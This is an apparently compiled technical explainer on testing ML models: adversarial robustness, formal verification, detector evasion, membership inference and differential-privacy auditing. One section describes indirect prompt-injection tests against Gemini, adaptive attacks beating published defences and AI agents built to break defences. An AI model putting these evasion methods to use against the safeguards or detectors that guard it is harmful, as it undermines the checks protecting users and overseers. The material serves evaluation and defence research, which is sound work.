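Stronger tests of neural networks repeat the gradient step many times, pulling the input back whenever it exceeds the limit. AutoAttack, a widely used set of tests, combines four attacks: two versions of this repeated gradient search, one attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and one that needs no gradients (*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, 2026). AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robustness, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

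If AutoAttack finds nothing, the model may be robust or the search may have failed. Some defences make the gradients useless to the search without removing the inputs that fool the model, a problem called gradient masking. A weak attack can also make a model look more robust than it is. Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to a network's training, and the network's error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They measured both rates with a one-step attack, so the result doesn't show how well the network would resist a longer search.

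Random testing provides even less assurance. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calculates that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion cases. An attacker who searches for that fault may find it quickly.

### Fuzzing and coverage

Software testers use fuzzing to find crashes. They feed a program huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and keep those that reach parts of the code no earlier input reached. DeepXplore brought this idea to neural networks in 2017. *DeepEvolution* (2019) explains that DeepXplore measured "neuron coverage", the share of neurons the tests had activated, and ran each input through several networks built for the same task. If the networks disagreed, at least one was wrong, although the disagreement didn't show which. The method was hard to scale because it needed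 several networks, according to *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022).

*TensorFuzz* (2018) presented fuzzing as a way to debug neural networks. It kept an input to alter further if the network's internal activations on that input were far from those on all earlier inputs. In *DeepEvolution*'s comparison, a more directed search was better than TensorFuzz at finding faults caused by quantization (storing a network's numbers less precisely to save memory).

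High neuron coverage is weak evidence that a model is safe. *DeepSmartFuzzer* (2019) compares it to statement coverage in software, the share of a program's statements that the tests have run. Running every statement once doesn't test the statements in every combination. Similarly, a few inputs might be enough to switch on every neuron in a 300-neuron network once, but if each neuron is either on or off, the network has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) patterns of activity. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) still uses neuron coverage, but to choose which inputs to alter next, which is easier to defend than using it as a safety score.

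### Proving that no such input exists

For the bank's linear model, a developer can use arithmetic to rule out an attack. Changing each feature by at most ε can raise the score by at most 5ε, and the applicant needs a rise of more than 0.4, so no change of less than 0.08 per feature will produce an approval. Formal verification is meant to give the same kind of guarantee for neural networks.

Networks are hard to verify because they are nonlinear. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero, so a verifier may have to consider two cases for every neuron. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons. *Reluplex* (2017) delayed splitting into cases for as long as possible and could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier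 methods. Its test case was a prototype system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions.

The leading tools now calculate upper and lower bounds on each layer's values that hold for every permitted input. If the bounds rule out a wrong answer, the proof is complete. Otherwise the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and repeats the calculation until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

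An annual competition measures how well this works. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, ran 13 tools on cloud computers of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems, proving the property in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in 1,182.

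That 94% success rate doesn't apply to networks in general. The participants voted on which benchmarks to include, and 1,080 of the problems involved sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. The largest network had 138 million parameters. Two of the networks were transformers, the design behind most language models, but their proposers had shrunk them to about 70,000 parameters each.

One benchmark used image classifiers trained to make proofs easier. Its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives the results for three of the six networks. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are collections of small photographs. A change of 2/255 moves each colour value by at most two steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

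| Images and permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with proof | Checks timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

In the first row, the network classifies 66% of the images correctly and provably keeps the right answer under every permitted change. Since 6.6% of the checks timed out without a result, the true share could be as high as 72.6%.

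A proof covers only the changes in its specification. A network proven stable when colours shift by two steps may still fail on a rotated image. Verifiers also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded one wrong or unsupported answer from the winning tool, 94 from the fourth-placed tool and 955 from an unfinished new entry with a known bug. Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the rounding can matter when an input lies very close to the decision boundary.

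*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that the organisers use to catch faulty verifiers. Every network in it has a known counterexample that standard gradient searches struggle to find, so a tool that claims to prove there is none probably has a bug. The benchmark also shows that a model can pass a gradient-based test and still have a fault within the tested range.

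### Detecting crafted inputs in use

An operator can also screen inputs as they arrive. Some detectors are separate classifiers trained to recognise crafted inputs, while others look for unusual activity inside the main model, as activation analysis does. Devos and colleagues' tree-based score is of the second kind, but it was tested only against attackers who did not try to evade it.

Many detectors that passed such tests later failed. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detection methods from seven papers and defeated all of them once the attack took the detector into account. Several did poorly even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was in use. Two later reviews of other defences, described in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), defeated seven of nine accepted at ICLR in 2018 and then all thirteen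 in a group published between 2018 and 2020. By 2025 the total number of defeated defences was over 50, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025).

A detector is another function of the input, so an attacker who knows it can look for inputs that pass the detector and also fool the model.

Tramèr (2021) proved a more general limit in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. A detector that is robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2. A robust detector here accepts a clean image with the correct label, and either rejects or correctly labels every version of it within distance ε. If the detector rejects a version altered by at most ε/2, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of that version for an input the detector accepts, and uses its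 label. The search always succeeds because the clean image is within that range. Any input it finds is at most ε from the clean image, so the label is correct.

The theorem can be used to check published claims. A detector that is 90% robust to changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would imply a classifier that is 90% robust at 4/255, when the best known figure was about 79%. Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. The implied classifier relies on a search that would take too long to be practical, so the theorem doesn't rule out a good detector. Tramèr is still sceptical because lack of data, more than lack of computing power, seems to limit robustness, and the construction needs no extra data.

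Some detectors have held up better. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) retested defences against printed patches that hide objects from a camera. An attacker who knew the defence easily bypassed SAC, but PAD remained robust. The paper's explanation is partly that PAD relies on a complex model, which makes attacks hard to optimise, so a better search might still succeed.

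### What a sound evaluation requires

The accepted standard is now to test a defence against an adaptive attacker, who designs the attack with the defence in mind. Carlini and colleagues argue that tests against attackers unaware of the defence have very limited value. The developer should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and keep secret only something like a cryptographic key, which is easy to replace and which the attacker can't discover through queries.

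The claim also has to be specific enough to refute. "Robust to adversarial examples" is too vague, whereas "at least 60% accurate when every pixel may change by up to 2/255" is testable. The tester should then design several kinds of attack for this particular defence, including some that don't use gradients, and run each attack until it stops improving. The tester can check an attack by removing the limit on the size of the change. An attack that still fails is probably broken, because with no limit it could replace the whole image.

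*Learning to Verify* (2026) says that an evaluation of a detector should attack it directly and report how often the attacks succeeded, so that the detector doesn't seem strong only because the attacks were weak. *GraphRectify* (2026) ends its evaluation with attacks aimed at the classifier and the detector together. The standard attacks need checking too. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that flawed tests can invalidate a claim of robustness, and presents AttackBench, a public ranking of attack implementations.

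Worst-case tests can still miss simple image edits. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had simply cropped, masked or blurred images. Developers should test for these edits too, since a test that limits changes to 2/255 per pixel excludes them.

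No current defence meets all these demands without serious drawbacks. Adversarial training has survived the most scrutiny, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that it scales poorly, protects only against the kind of change used in training and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. It can also weaken privacy.

### Language models and AI testers

Language models are harder to test than image models because nobody can define the permitted change. Keeping ε small ensures that an image of a cat still looks like a cat, but a user can send a language model any text. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the problem of small changes to images, which itself remains largely unsolved.

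Scoring these tests is also a problem, because testers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is useless. A defence that filters outputs in much the same way as the judge can also score almost perfectly while missing everything the judge misses. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) finds that automated attacks have made testing broader and easier to repeat, but that judges are unreliable and many tests suit narrow benchmarks better than realistic threats.

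Adaptive attacks matter as much for language models as they do for images. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes tests of Google's Gemini 2.0 against instructions hidden in the material it processes. The testers combined eight defences with three automated attacks and ran each attack in two versions, an adaptive one optimised against the defended model and a non-adaptive one optimised against the undefended model. The adaptive version did at least as well in 16 of the 24 combinations, but the non-adaptive version did better in the other eight, so a developer should run both and judge the defence by whichever succeeds more often. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites two broader studies from 2025. In one, adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of eight published defences, and in the other they succeeded more than 90% of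 the time against twelve.

Thorough retesting takes expert time, which AI agents could reduce. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents could defeat published defences for image classifiers. They gave each agent a paper and its code and asked for a program that produced adversarial examples. They found 211 suitable papers with public code but could get the code to run for only 46. These yielded 51 implementations, and they added 24 simplified ones from a self-study course.

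The agent that did best against the real defences defeated 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. Another agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, defeated 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. Much of the difficulty seems to come from messy research code, so results on tidy exercises overstate how useful an agent is as a tester. These scores date from March 2025, and the models tested are now several generations old.

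Vibecheck, which was written over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second in the 2026 verification competition. It solved 3,108 problems, and Ladner and colleagues recorded no wrong answers from it. Agents suit this kind of work because a developer can check a proposed counterexample by running the model on it, without having to trust the agent. An agent's report that it found nothing is much harder to check.

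## Can a developer test whether a model reveals who was in its training data?

Membership leaks are harder to notice than adversarial examples, because they show in the model's confidence rather than in wrong answers. Training lowers the loss on the training records in particular, so a model usually gives the correct answer a higher probability on those records than on similar ones it wasn't trained on. An attacker who can query the model and already has a copy of someone's record can use this difference to infer whether the record was in the training data. Developers can run the same attack on their own model and check the results, because they know which records were in the training data.

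Since the attacker already has the record, the harm comes from what the people in the training data have in common. Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning*, give the example of a model associated with a certain disease. Anyone who learns that a person's clinical record was used to train it learns that the person probably has the disease. The idea of membership inference came from genetics, where Homer and others showed that published statistics about a genomic dataset could reveal whether a particular genome was in it. Hu and colleagues also cite a NIST report that counts membership inference as a breach of confidentiality. Membership reveals almost nothing, however, if a tax office trains a model on every taxpayer in the country, for instance.

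### Why a loss threshold is not enough

The simplest test, which Yeom and others described in 2018, classifies a record as a member of the training set if the model's loss on it is below some threshold. Carlini, Chien and colleagues tried it in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) on an image classifier they had trained on 25,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, with another 25,000 kept as non-members. The classifier was 92% accurate on new images.

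The test was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable. The 1% of images with the highest loss were all non-members, so an attacker could use the test to tell who was not in the data, but that information is rarely sensitive.

The loss threshold fails because some records are easier to classify than others. A clear photograph of a ship may have a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and compared each image's loss on models that had trained on it with its loss on models that had not. Some images had a low loss on both. The most exposed records are unusual ones, which had a high loss when left out and a very low loss when included.

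A tester therefore needs to know how a model would treat this particular record if it had not trained on it. Reference models can provide an estimate. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues introduced them in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), which presented the first such attack on machine learning models. They knew which records each reference model had trained on, so they could train a classifier to tell members from non-members by the models' outputs. The attack worked on models trained by commercial services from Google and Amazon, and one of the datasets held hospital discharge records. Its weakness was that the classifier applied the same rule to every record of a given class, however easy or hard the record was.

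### The likelihood-ratio test

Carlini and colleagues' own test, the Likelihood Ratio Attack or LiRA, makes a separate comparison for each record:

1. Train many reference models on random halves of a pool of data, so that each record is in the training set of half the models.
2. For the record in question, note the probability p that each reference model gives to the correct answer, and convert it to φ = ln(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, while φ roughly follows a bell curve.
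3. Calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of φ for the models trained with the record ("in") and for those trained without it ("out").
4. Compute φ for the model under test, and compare how well it fits the two curves:

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ_out)

Here N is the height of the normal curve at φ. A ratio well above 1 is evidence that the record was in the training data.

Suppose a hospital tests one patient's record, using the loss in place of φ to keep the numbers simple. Reference models trained with the record have a mean loss of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Those trained without it have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The hospital's model has a loss of 0.4 on the record. At 0.4, the "in" curve has a height of about 1.76 and the "out" curve about 0.023, so the ratio is about 77 to 1 in favor of membership. A loss threshold of 0.3 would have missed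 this patient, and it would have flagged any easy record with a loss of 0.1, whether or not the model was trained on it.

The odds that the patient was in the data depend on both the ratio and the share of tested records that are members. If one in 1,000 tested records is a member, a ratio of 77 means a probability of about 7%.

Attackers who test many people therefore need very few false positives. Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers should judge attacks by how many training-set members the attacks find at a false positive rate of 0.1% or less. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results. The third test, by Long and others, makes confident guesses only about outliers.

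| Test | Average accuracy | Members found at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Classifier trained on reference models' outputs | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Outliers only | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA, with 256 reference models | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The outlier test ranks last on average accuracy, even though it reliably identifies far more people than the two tests above it. LiRA is only about four points more accurate than the loss threshold. But with 25,000 members and as many non-members, it would correctly identify 8.4% of the members, or about 2,100 people, and wrongly identify 25 non-members as members.

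### Running the test

Carlini and colleagues released their code through the TensorFlow Privacy repository, an open-source library. Another open-source tool, Privacy Meter, includes the tests that Ye, Maddi and colleagues developed in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021). They report that organisations increasingly use membership inference in data protection impact assessments, which are reviews carried out before processing sensitive data.

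Ye and colleagues point out that different versions of the experiment measure different things. If the tester draws new data, trains a new model and picks a new record each time, the result describes the training method on average. If the tester keeps the model fixed, the result describes the leak from that one release. To find out how exposed one patient is, the tester has to fix that patient's record and train many models with and without it.

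Training the reference models takes the most computation. Each of the CIFAR-10 models took about six minutes to train, so training 256 of them one after another would take about 26 hours, and the same set can be used to test every record. A version that needs less computation uses only models trained without the record and checks whether the tested model's confidence is unusually high compared with theirs. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found at most a fifth fewer members than the full test.

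The ratio of a model's test loss to its training loss may be a warning sign that takes even less computation, because developers can calculate it without running an attack. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports a strong relationship between this ratio and LiRA's success. But the ratio is an average, so it doesn't show which people are exposed. Carlini and colleagues also found that good average performance can mislead. Their CIFAR-10 models, which had 90% test accuracy, were easier to attack at low false positive rates than their ImageNet model, which had only 65%.

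### Does it work on language models?

Few organisations can afford to train even one extra copy of a large language model, so researchers have mostly used tests that need no reference models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) surveys these tests. The perplexity test applies a loss threshold to a whole text. Min-K% uses only the tokens (words or word fragments) to which the model gave the lowest probabilities, on the assumption that a text from the training data contains few very unlikely tokens. The zlib test adjusts the loss for how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text, since repetitive text is easy to predict even if it wasn't in the training data.

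In fair trials, these tests often did little better than guessing. Either the tests were too weak or language models are hard to attack this way. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) investigated which explanation was right by running LiRA in full. The researchers trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text, using over 20 billion tokens. They drew members and non-members at random from the same pool.

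LiRA clearly beat guessing, but not by much. Hayes and colleagues trained each model for one pass over about 20 tokens per parameter, which is a typical setup. The AUC was highest, at 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters and only 0.553 for the largest model. More reference models would probably not have helped much, because doubling the number from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

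The individual verdicts were also unreliable. For a model with 140 million parameters, Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members, out of a pool of about 14 million, and found that 287 were not members. Many other verdicts could change if the model were trained on the same data in a different order. A high score did not mean that an attacker could make the model reproduce the text, which is a separate kind of leak.

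Training repeatedly on the same data made the attack much stronger. When Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model for one pass over its data, the attack had an AUC of 0.620. When they instead made two passes over half the data, for the same total amount of training, the AUC was 0.744. Ten passes raised the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model from 0.573 to 0.797. Texts seen late in training were more vulnerable than those seen early, and the most vulnerable texts tended to be long. With the amount of data held constant, the attack worked better on larger models.

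These results make it unlikely that the weaker tests can reliably identify individual texts in a model's training data if the model was trained in one pass over that data. The question remains open for today's leading models, which are far larger and may be trained on some of their data many times.

### How benchmarks misled

Several earlier studies had reported AUCs of about 0.8 on language models without using any reference models. Many of the benchmarks behind these results compared texts from different periods. WikiMIA, for example, used Wikipedia text from before 2017 as members and text from after 2023 as non-members. An article about an event in February 2023 can't have been in an older model's training data, which is clear from the article alone, so a test that seems to detect membership may only be detecting dates, topics or style.

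In *OLMO-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to remove these differences. It uses OLMo 2, a family of language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters whose training data are public. Non-members came from the same nine kinds of source as the training data, such as academic papers, code and forum answers. Shi and colleagues discarded any candidate with 20% or more of its 13-token sequences in the training data. They then chose members that matched the non-members in vocabulary and, where possible, in date and quality. As a check, they trained a classifier to guess membership from the words alone. Its AUC was within 0.02 of 0.5 for every kind of text.

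On this benchmark, 15 tests that need no labelled examples had an average AUC of 0.58. The best was zlib, one of the oldest and simplest, with 0.68. Three tests trained on labelled examples did no better. Performance improved with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then levelled off.

Curated mathematics problems were an exception. The more effective tests had an average AUC of 0.86 on these problems and 0.59 on everything else. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, zlib reached 0.99 with the largest model. The number of copies in the training data did not explain the difference, because ordinary web pages with more copies were harder to detect. A low average on web text therefore does not show that a small, carefully prepared dataset would be hard to detect.

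Shi and colleagues also made a mismatched version of the benchmark by choosing members without regard to date, quality or vocabulary. Every test's AUC changed significantly on some kinds of text, in one case by 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, the mismatch raised the perplexity test's AUC by 0.29 and lowered zlib's by 0.31, so a developer who uses a mismatched benchmark can miss a real leak or find one that doesn't exist.

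The corrected benchmark still relies mainly on AUC. It has only 113 to 1,040 non-members for each kind of text, which is too few to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%, since 0.1% of 1,040 is about one text. Baidoo and Diboo (2026), in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*, object to accuracy and AUC in general and ask researchers to report true positive rates at false positive rates of 1% or less. The CIFAR-10 results show that they are right about this.

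Baidoo and Diboo's proposed replacement is less convincing. It combines five signals into a single score, and they illustrate it with an attack that has an AUC of 0.7 but gives members an average score of about 0.55 and non-members about 0.525. These figures come from assumed weights, not an experiment, and the weights add up to 1.1 although the method requires a total of 1. Baidoo and Diboo also say that Hayes and colleagues selected members and non-members after training, but both groups were random samples from one pool, so the criticism of mismatched data doesn't apply to that study.

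### Fine-tuned models leak more

A hospital or law firm is more likely to fine-tune an existing language model than to train one from scratch. Fine-tuning is riskier for the people in the data. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that it uses far smaller datasets and often goes over them several times, both of which encourage memorisation. The attacker can also use the original model as a reference model, because it is often public and was not trained on the private data.

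In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on 10,000 educational texts, going over them three times, then compared its loss on each token with the original model's. The loss fell by an average of 0.393 per token on the training texts and 0.331 on new texts of the same kind. The largest falls did not help distinguish the two groups because they came from specialist terms used throughout the subject, and a few such terms can dominate a text's average.

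Their attack therefore moves a short window along the text and compares the two models' losses within it. Each window counts as one vote for or against membership, so an extreme token affects only the few votes from windows that contain it. Across 11 datasets, the attack had an average AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the best earlier attack. At a false positive rate of 1%, it found 14.6% of members instead of 5.2%. The attacker needs the loss on every token, which some services provide and which anyone can compute for a model with public parameters. A developer can always run this test, and it requires no extra training.

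Training fewer parameters can reduce the leak. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small added set. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested it on a language model with 8 billion parameters that fills in masked words. Full fine-tuning gave an attack AUC of 0.850. LoRA with about 4% of the parameters trainable lowered it to 0.528, close to the 0.5 of random guessing. A larger LoRA setting fitted the data better but raised the AUC to 0.638. The test covered only one model and one dataset, so a developer who relies on LoRA for privacy should repeat it on their own model.

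### What a failed test means

A successful attack shows that a model leaks at least as much as the attack revealed, but a failed attack doesn't show that the model is private, because a different attack or different reference models might succeed. Several training methods had seemed private because they resisted older attacks, and Carlini and colleagues warned that LiRA might break them. Only a mathematical guarantee such as differential privacy limits what every possible attack can reveal.

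The quality of the reference model matters too. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compares four levels of access to a reference model in a controlled study of OLMo 2, from none to an exact twin trained without the document in question. The twin is the strongest reference. No real attacker would have it, but a developer could train one, at least for a small model, and so run a more demanding test than any outsider could. The study also shows how to obtain fair non-members by pairing similar documents before training and flipping a coin to decide which of each pair to leave out.

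Someone auditing a finished model can't go back and do this. If the only available non-members differ from the training data, the auditor may mistake a difference in subject or style for a leak. Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) propose a correction in *Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing Without Retraining*. They use the available non-members to learn how the test's score depends on content, then predict how non-members resembling the training data would have scored. These predictions get worse as the two groups become less alike, so the researchers also estimate the likely error and subtract it from the measured leak. In their experiments, the estimates became much more stable. The method still assumes that non-members with similar content get similar scores wherever they come from.

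### Can a test prove that a company used a text?

Authors and publishers who suspect that a company trained on their work have tried to use the same tests as evidence. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) distinguishes this use from a developer's internal audit because the model's owner can dispute the result. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that tests often misclassify records similar to a training record as members of the training set. If an investigator tells a court that a company used certain sensitive data, the company can dispute the claim by showing how often the test is wrong about similar records.

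In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) object more generally that convincing evidence needs a known false positive rate, meaning the chance that the test would flag a model trained without the text. To measure it, the accuser would have to train many models in the same way but without the text. Outsiders don't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and they couldn't afford to train many copies of a large model.

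One substitute accusers have tried is to compare the disputed text with texts published after the model's training data ended, but this brings back the problem of dates. Researchers reduced that problem for OpenLLaMA, an open language model, by comparing scientific papers from the month before its cutoff with papers from the month after. Zhang and colleagues reply that the developers may have collected their papers much earlier. Neither group would then be in the training data, and the test would find nothing even if the developers had used older papers.

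Another approach, dataset inference, pools weak evidence from many texts by the same owner. In the version Wu and Cao describe, the owner collects texts that the developer may have trained on and others that it can't have, and runs several membership tests on each. A classifier learns to tell the two groups apart by their scores, and the owner uses held-back texts to check whether the difference is real. Maini and others suggested using unpublished drafts as the second group. If a model has a much lower loss on a newspaper's published articles than on its drafts, it probably trained on the articles.

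Zhang and colleagues see two faults in this. A final article is usually more polished than a draft, so it may be easier to predict even for a model that never trained on it. Publication also changes what other people write. Suppose J. K. Rowling had chosen at random between the names Harry Potter and Leo Osborne for her hero. A model that never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because its training data includes reviews, fan fiction and encyclopaedia entries about him. This second fault matters most for famous works. It would matter less for an obscure report that nobody quoted, though the owner would still have to show that the drafts were a fair comparison.

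A publisher can get a sound proof by planning ahead. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a random canary to each article, such as a nine-digit number hidden in the web page's code. The publisher later ranks all one billion possible numbers by the model's loss. If the model did not train on the article, the published number is no more likely than any other to be near the top, so:

false positive rate ≤ k / (number of possible canaries)

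where k is the rank the publisher requires. If the published number is among the 1,000 with the lowest loss, the chance of a false accusation is at most one in a million, and nobody has to train another model. The number has to be random and carry no meaning, so that nobody quotes it elsewhere.

Watermarking is a related method in which a language model slightly favours words from a secret random list as it generates text. A model trained on enough of this text learns the same preference, and Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that this is detectable when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked. They also accept word-for-word reproduction of a long passage as proof that a model was trained on it, since a model is very unlikely to produce such a passage by chance. Canaries and watermarks cannot help with text that a company has already collected. A developer might also remove hidden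 numbers while cleaning the data, and a number that appears only once may affect the model too little to be detected.

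## How can an audit find a bug in software that promises privacy?

The US Census Bureau, Apple and Google have all used differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits what any attack can reveal. But the guarantee comes from a proof about an algorithm, and programmers can make mistakes when they turn the algorithm into code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) cites researchers who checked published versions of one standard technique by hand and found that most were not private at all. A privacy audit looks for such mistakes by attacking the software. If the attack succeeds more often than the guarantee permits, the software does not meet the guarantee.

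### What the guarantee says

Suppose a hospital publishes the number of its patients who have diabetes. Someone who knows the status of every patient but one can work out the remaining patient's status by subtraction. The hospital can prevent this by adding random noise to the count, so that the published figure would have been about equally likely whether or not that patient was counted.

Differential privacy makes "about equally likely" exact. Let M be a randomised computation, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ by one record (neighbouring datasets). M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

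P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Epsilon limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome. Delta is a small allowance, such as one in 100,000, for cases that break this limit.

One patient can change the diabetes count by at most 1. This maximum change is the computation's sensitivity. The Laplace mechanism, a standard way to add noise, draws the noise from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and a scale of sensitivity ÷ ε. When the true count rises by 1, the noisy count's distribution shifts by 1, and its height at any point changes by a factor of at most e^ε. With an ε of 0.5, the noise moves the count up or down by an average of 2 patients.

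The table shows what different values of ε allow when δ is zero. For the last column, someone tosses a coin to decide whether to include a record, and an attacker guesses from the output whether it was included.

| ε | Largest change in an outcome's probability | Best possible accuracy of the guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 1.23 times | 55% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 4 | 55 times | 98% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% |

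Programmers can build large private programs out of small private steps. Further processing of an output can't weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again. When several computations use the same data, their combined privacy loss is at most the sum of their individual losses, so two releases with an ε of 1 have a combined ε of at most 2. The total loss a program is allowed is called its privacy budget.

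### Private training

A trained model is also the output of a computation on data, so the definition applies to it. In ordinary training, one unusual record can push the parameters a long way, which leaves no useful limit on sensitivity. The standard private method, DP-SGD, imposes a limit at every step. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, set it out as follows:

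1. Draw a random batch that includes each record with probability q.
2. For each record in the batch, compute the gradient g, which here lists the slope of the record's loss with respect to each parameter.
3. Clip the gradient. If it is longer than a limit c, shrink it to length c: g ← g × min(1, c / ‖g‖).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σc to each parameter's total.
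5. Move the parameters a small step against the noisy total, and repeat with a new batch.

If c is 1, a mislabelled record with a gradient of length 50 affects the total no more than a record with a gradient of length 1. Adding or removing any one record changes the total by at most c, and the noise is proportional to c.

Each step leaks a little, so the loss grows with the number of steps. For ℓ steps, Steinke and colleagues give a bound in a related measure of privacy loss, r, and a limit on the accuracy of any membership test when half the tested records are members:

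r = ℓ × ln(1 + q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1))

accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ √((e^r − 1) / (e^r + 3))

With 1,000 steps, batches of 1% of the data and a σ of 1, r is about 0.17, and no membership test can be right more than about 61% of the time. The protection usually reduces accuracy somewhat, since clipping and noise both distort what the model learns.

### How an attack can refute the guarantee

In the simplest audit, the auditor picks one record, trains some models with it and some without, and runs a membership test on each. Let S be the set of models for which the test answers "member". The probability that a model trained with the record falls in S is the test's true positive rate (TPR). For a model trained without the record, it is the false positive rate (FPR). Putting both into the definition gives

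TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

and therefore

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

The proof sets an upper limit on ε, and the audit sets a lower one. If the lower limit is above the upper one, the proof or the code has a mistake.

### A bug in published code

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD whose inventors had released their code. The method trained a classifier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to 98.9% accuracy with a claimed ε of 0.21 and δ of 0.00001. Tramèr and colleagues describe this as 30 times better than the state of the art.

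To make a record that would stand out, the auditors first took an image from the test set, gave it a wrong label and added a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They chose the image by training 1,000 models with each of the first 25 images in the test set, plus 1,000 with none of them. They used another 2,000 models to choose the membership test's rule: answer "member" if the model's loss on the image is below 2.64. Then they discarded all these models, because a record and a threshold chosen to suit one set of models will look more effective on that set than on new models.

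The auditors trained 100,000 models on MNIST's 60,000 training images and another 100,000 on the same images plus one extra image. The loss on the extra image was below 2.64 in 4,922 of the models trained with it and 174 of those trained without it. With an ε of 0.21, a false positive rate of 0.174% would permit a true positive rate of at most about 0.22%, but the measured rate was 4.922%.

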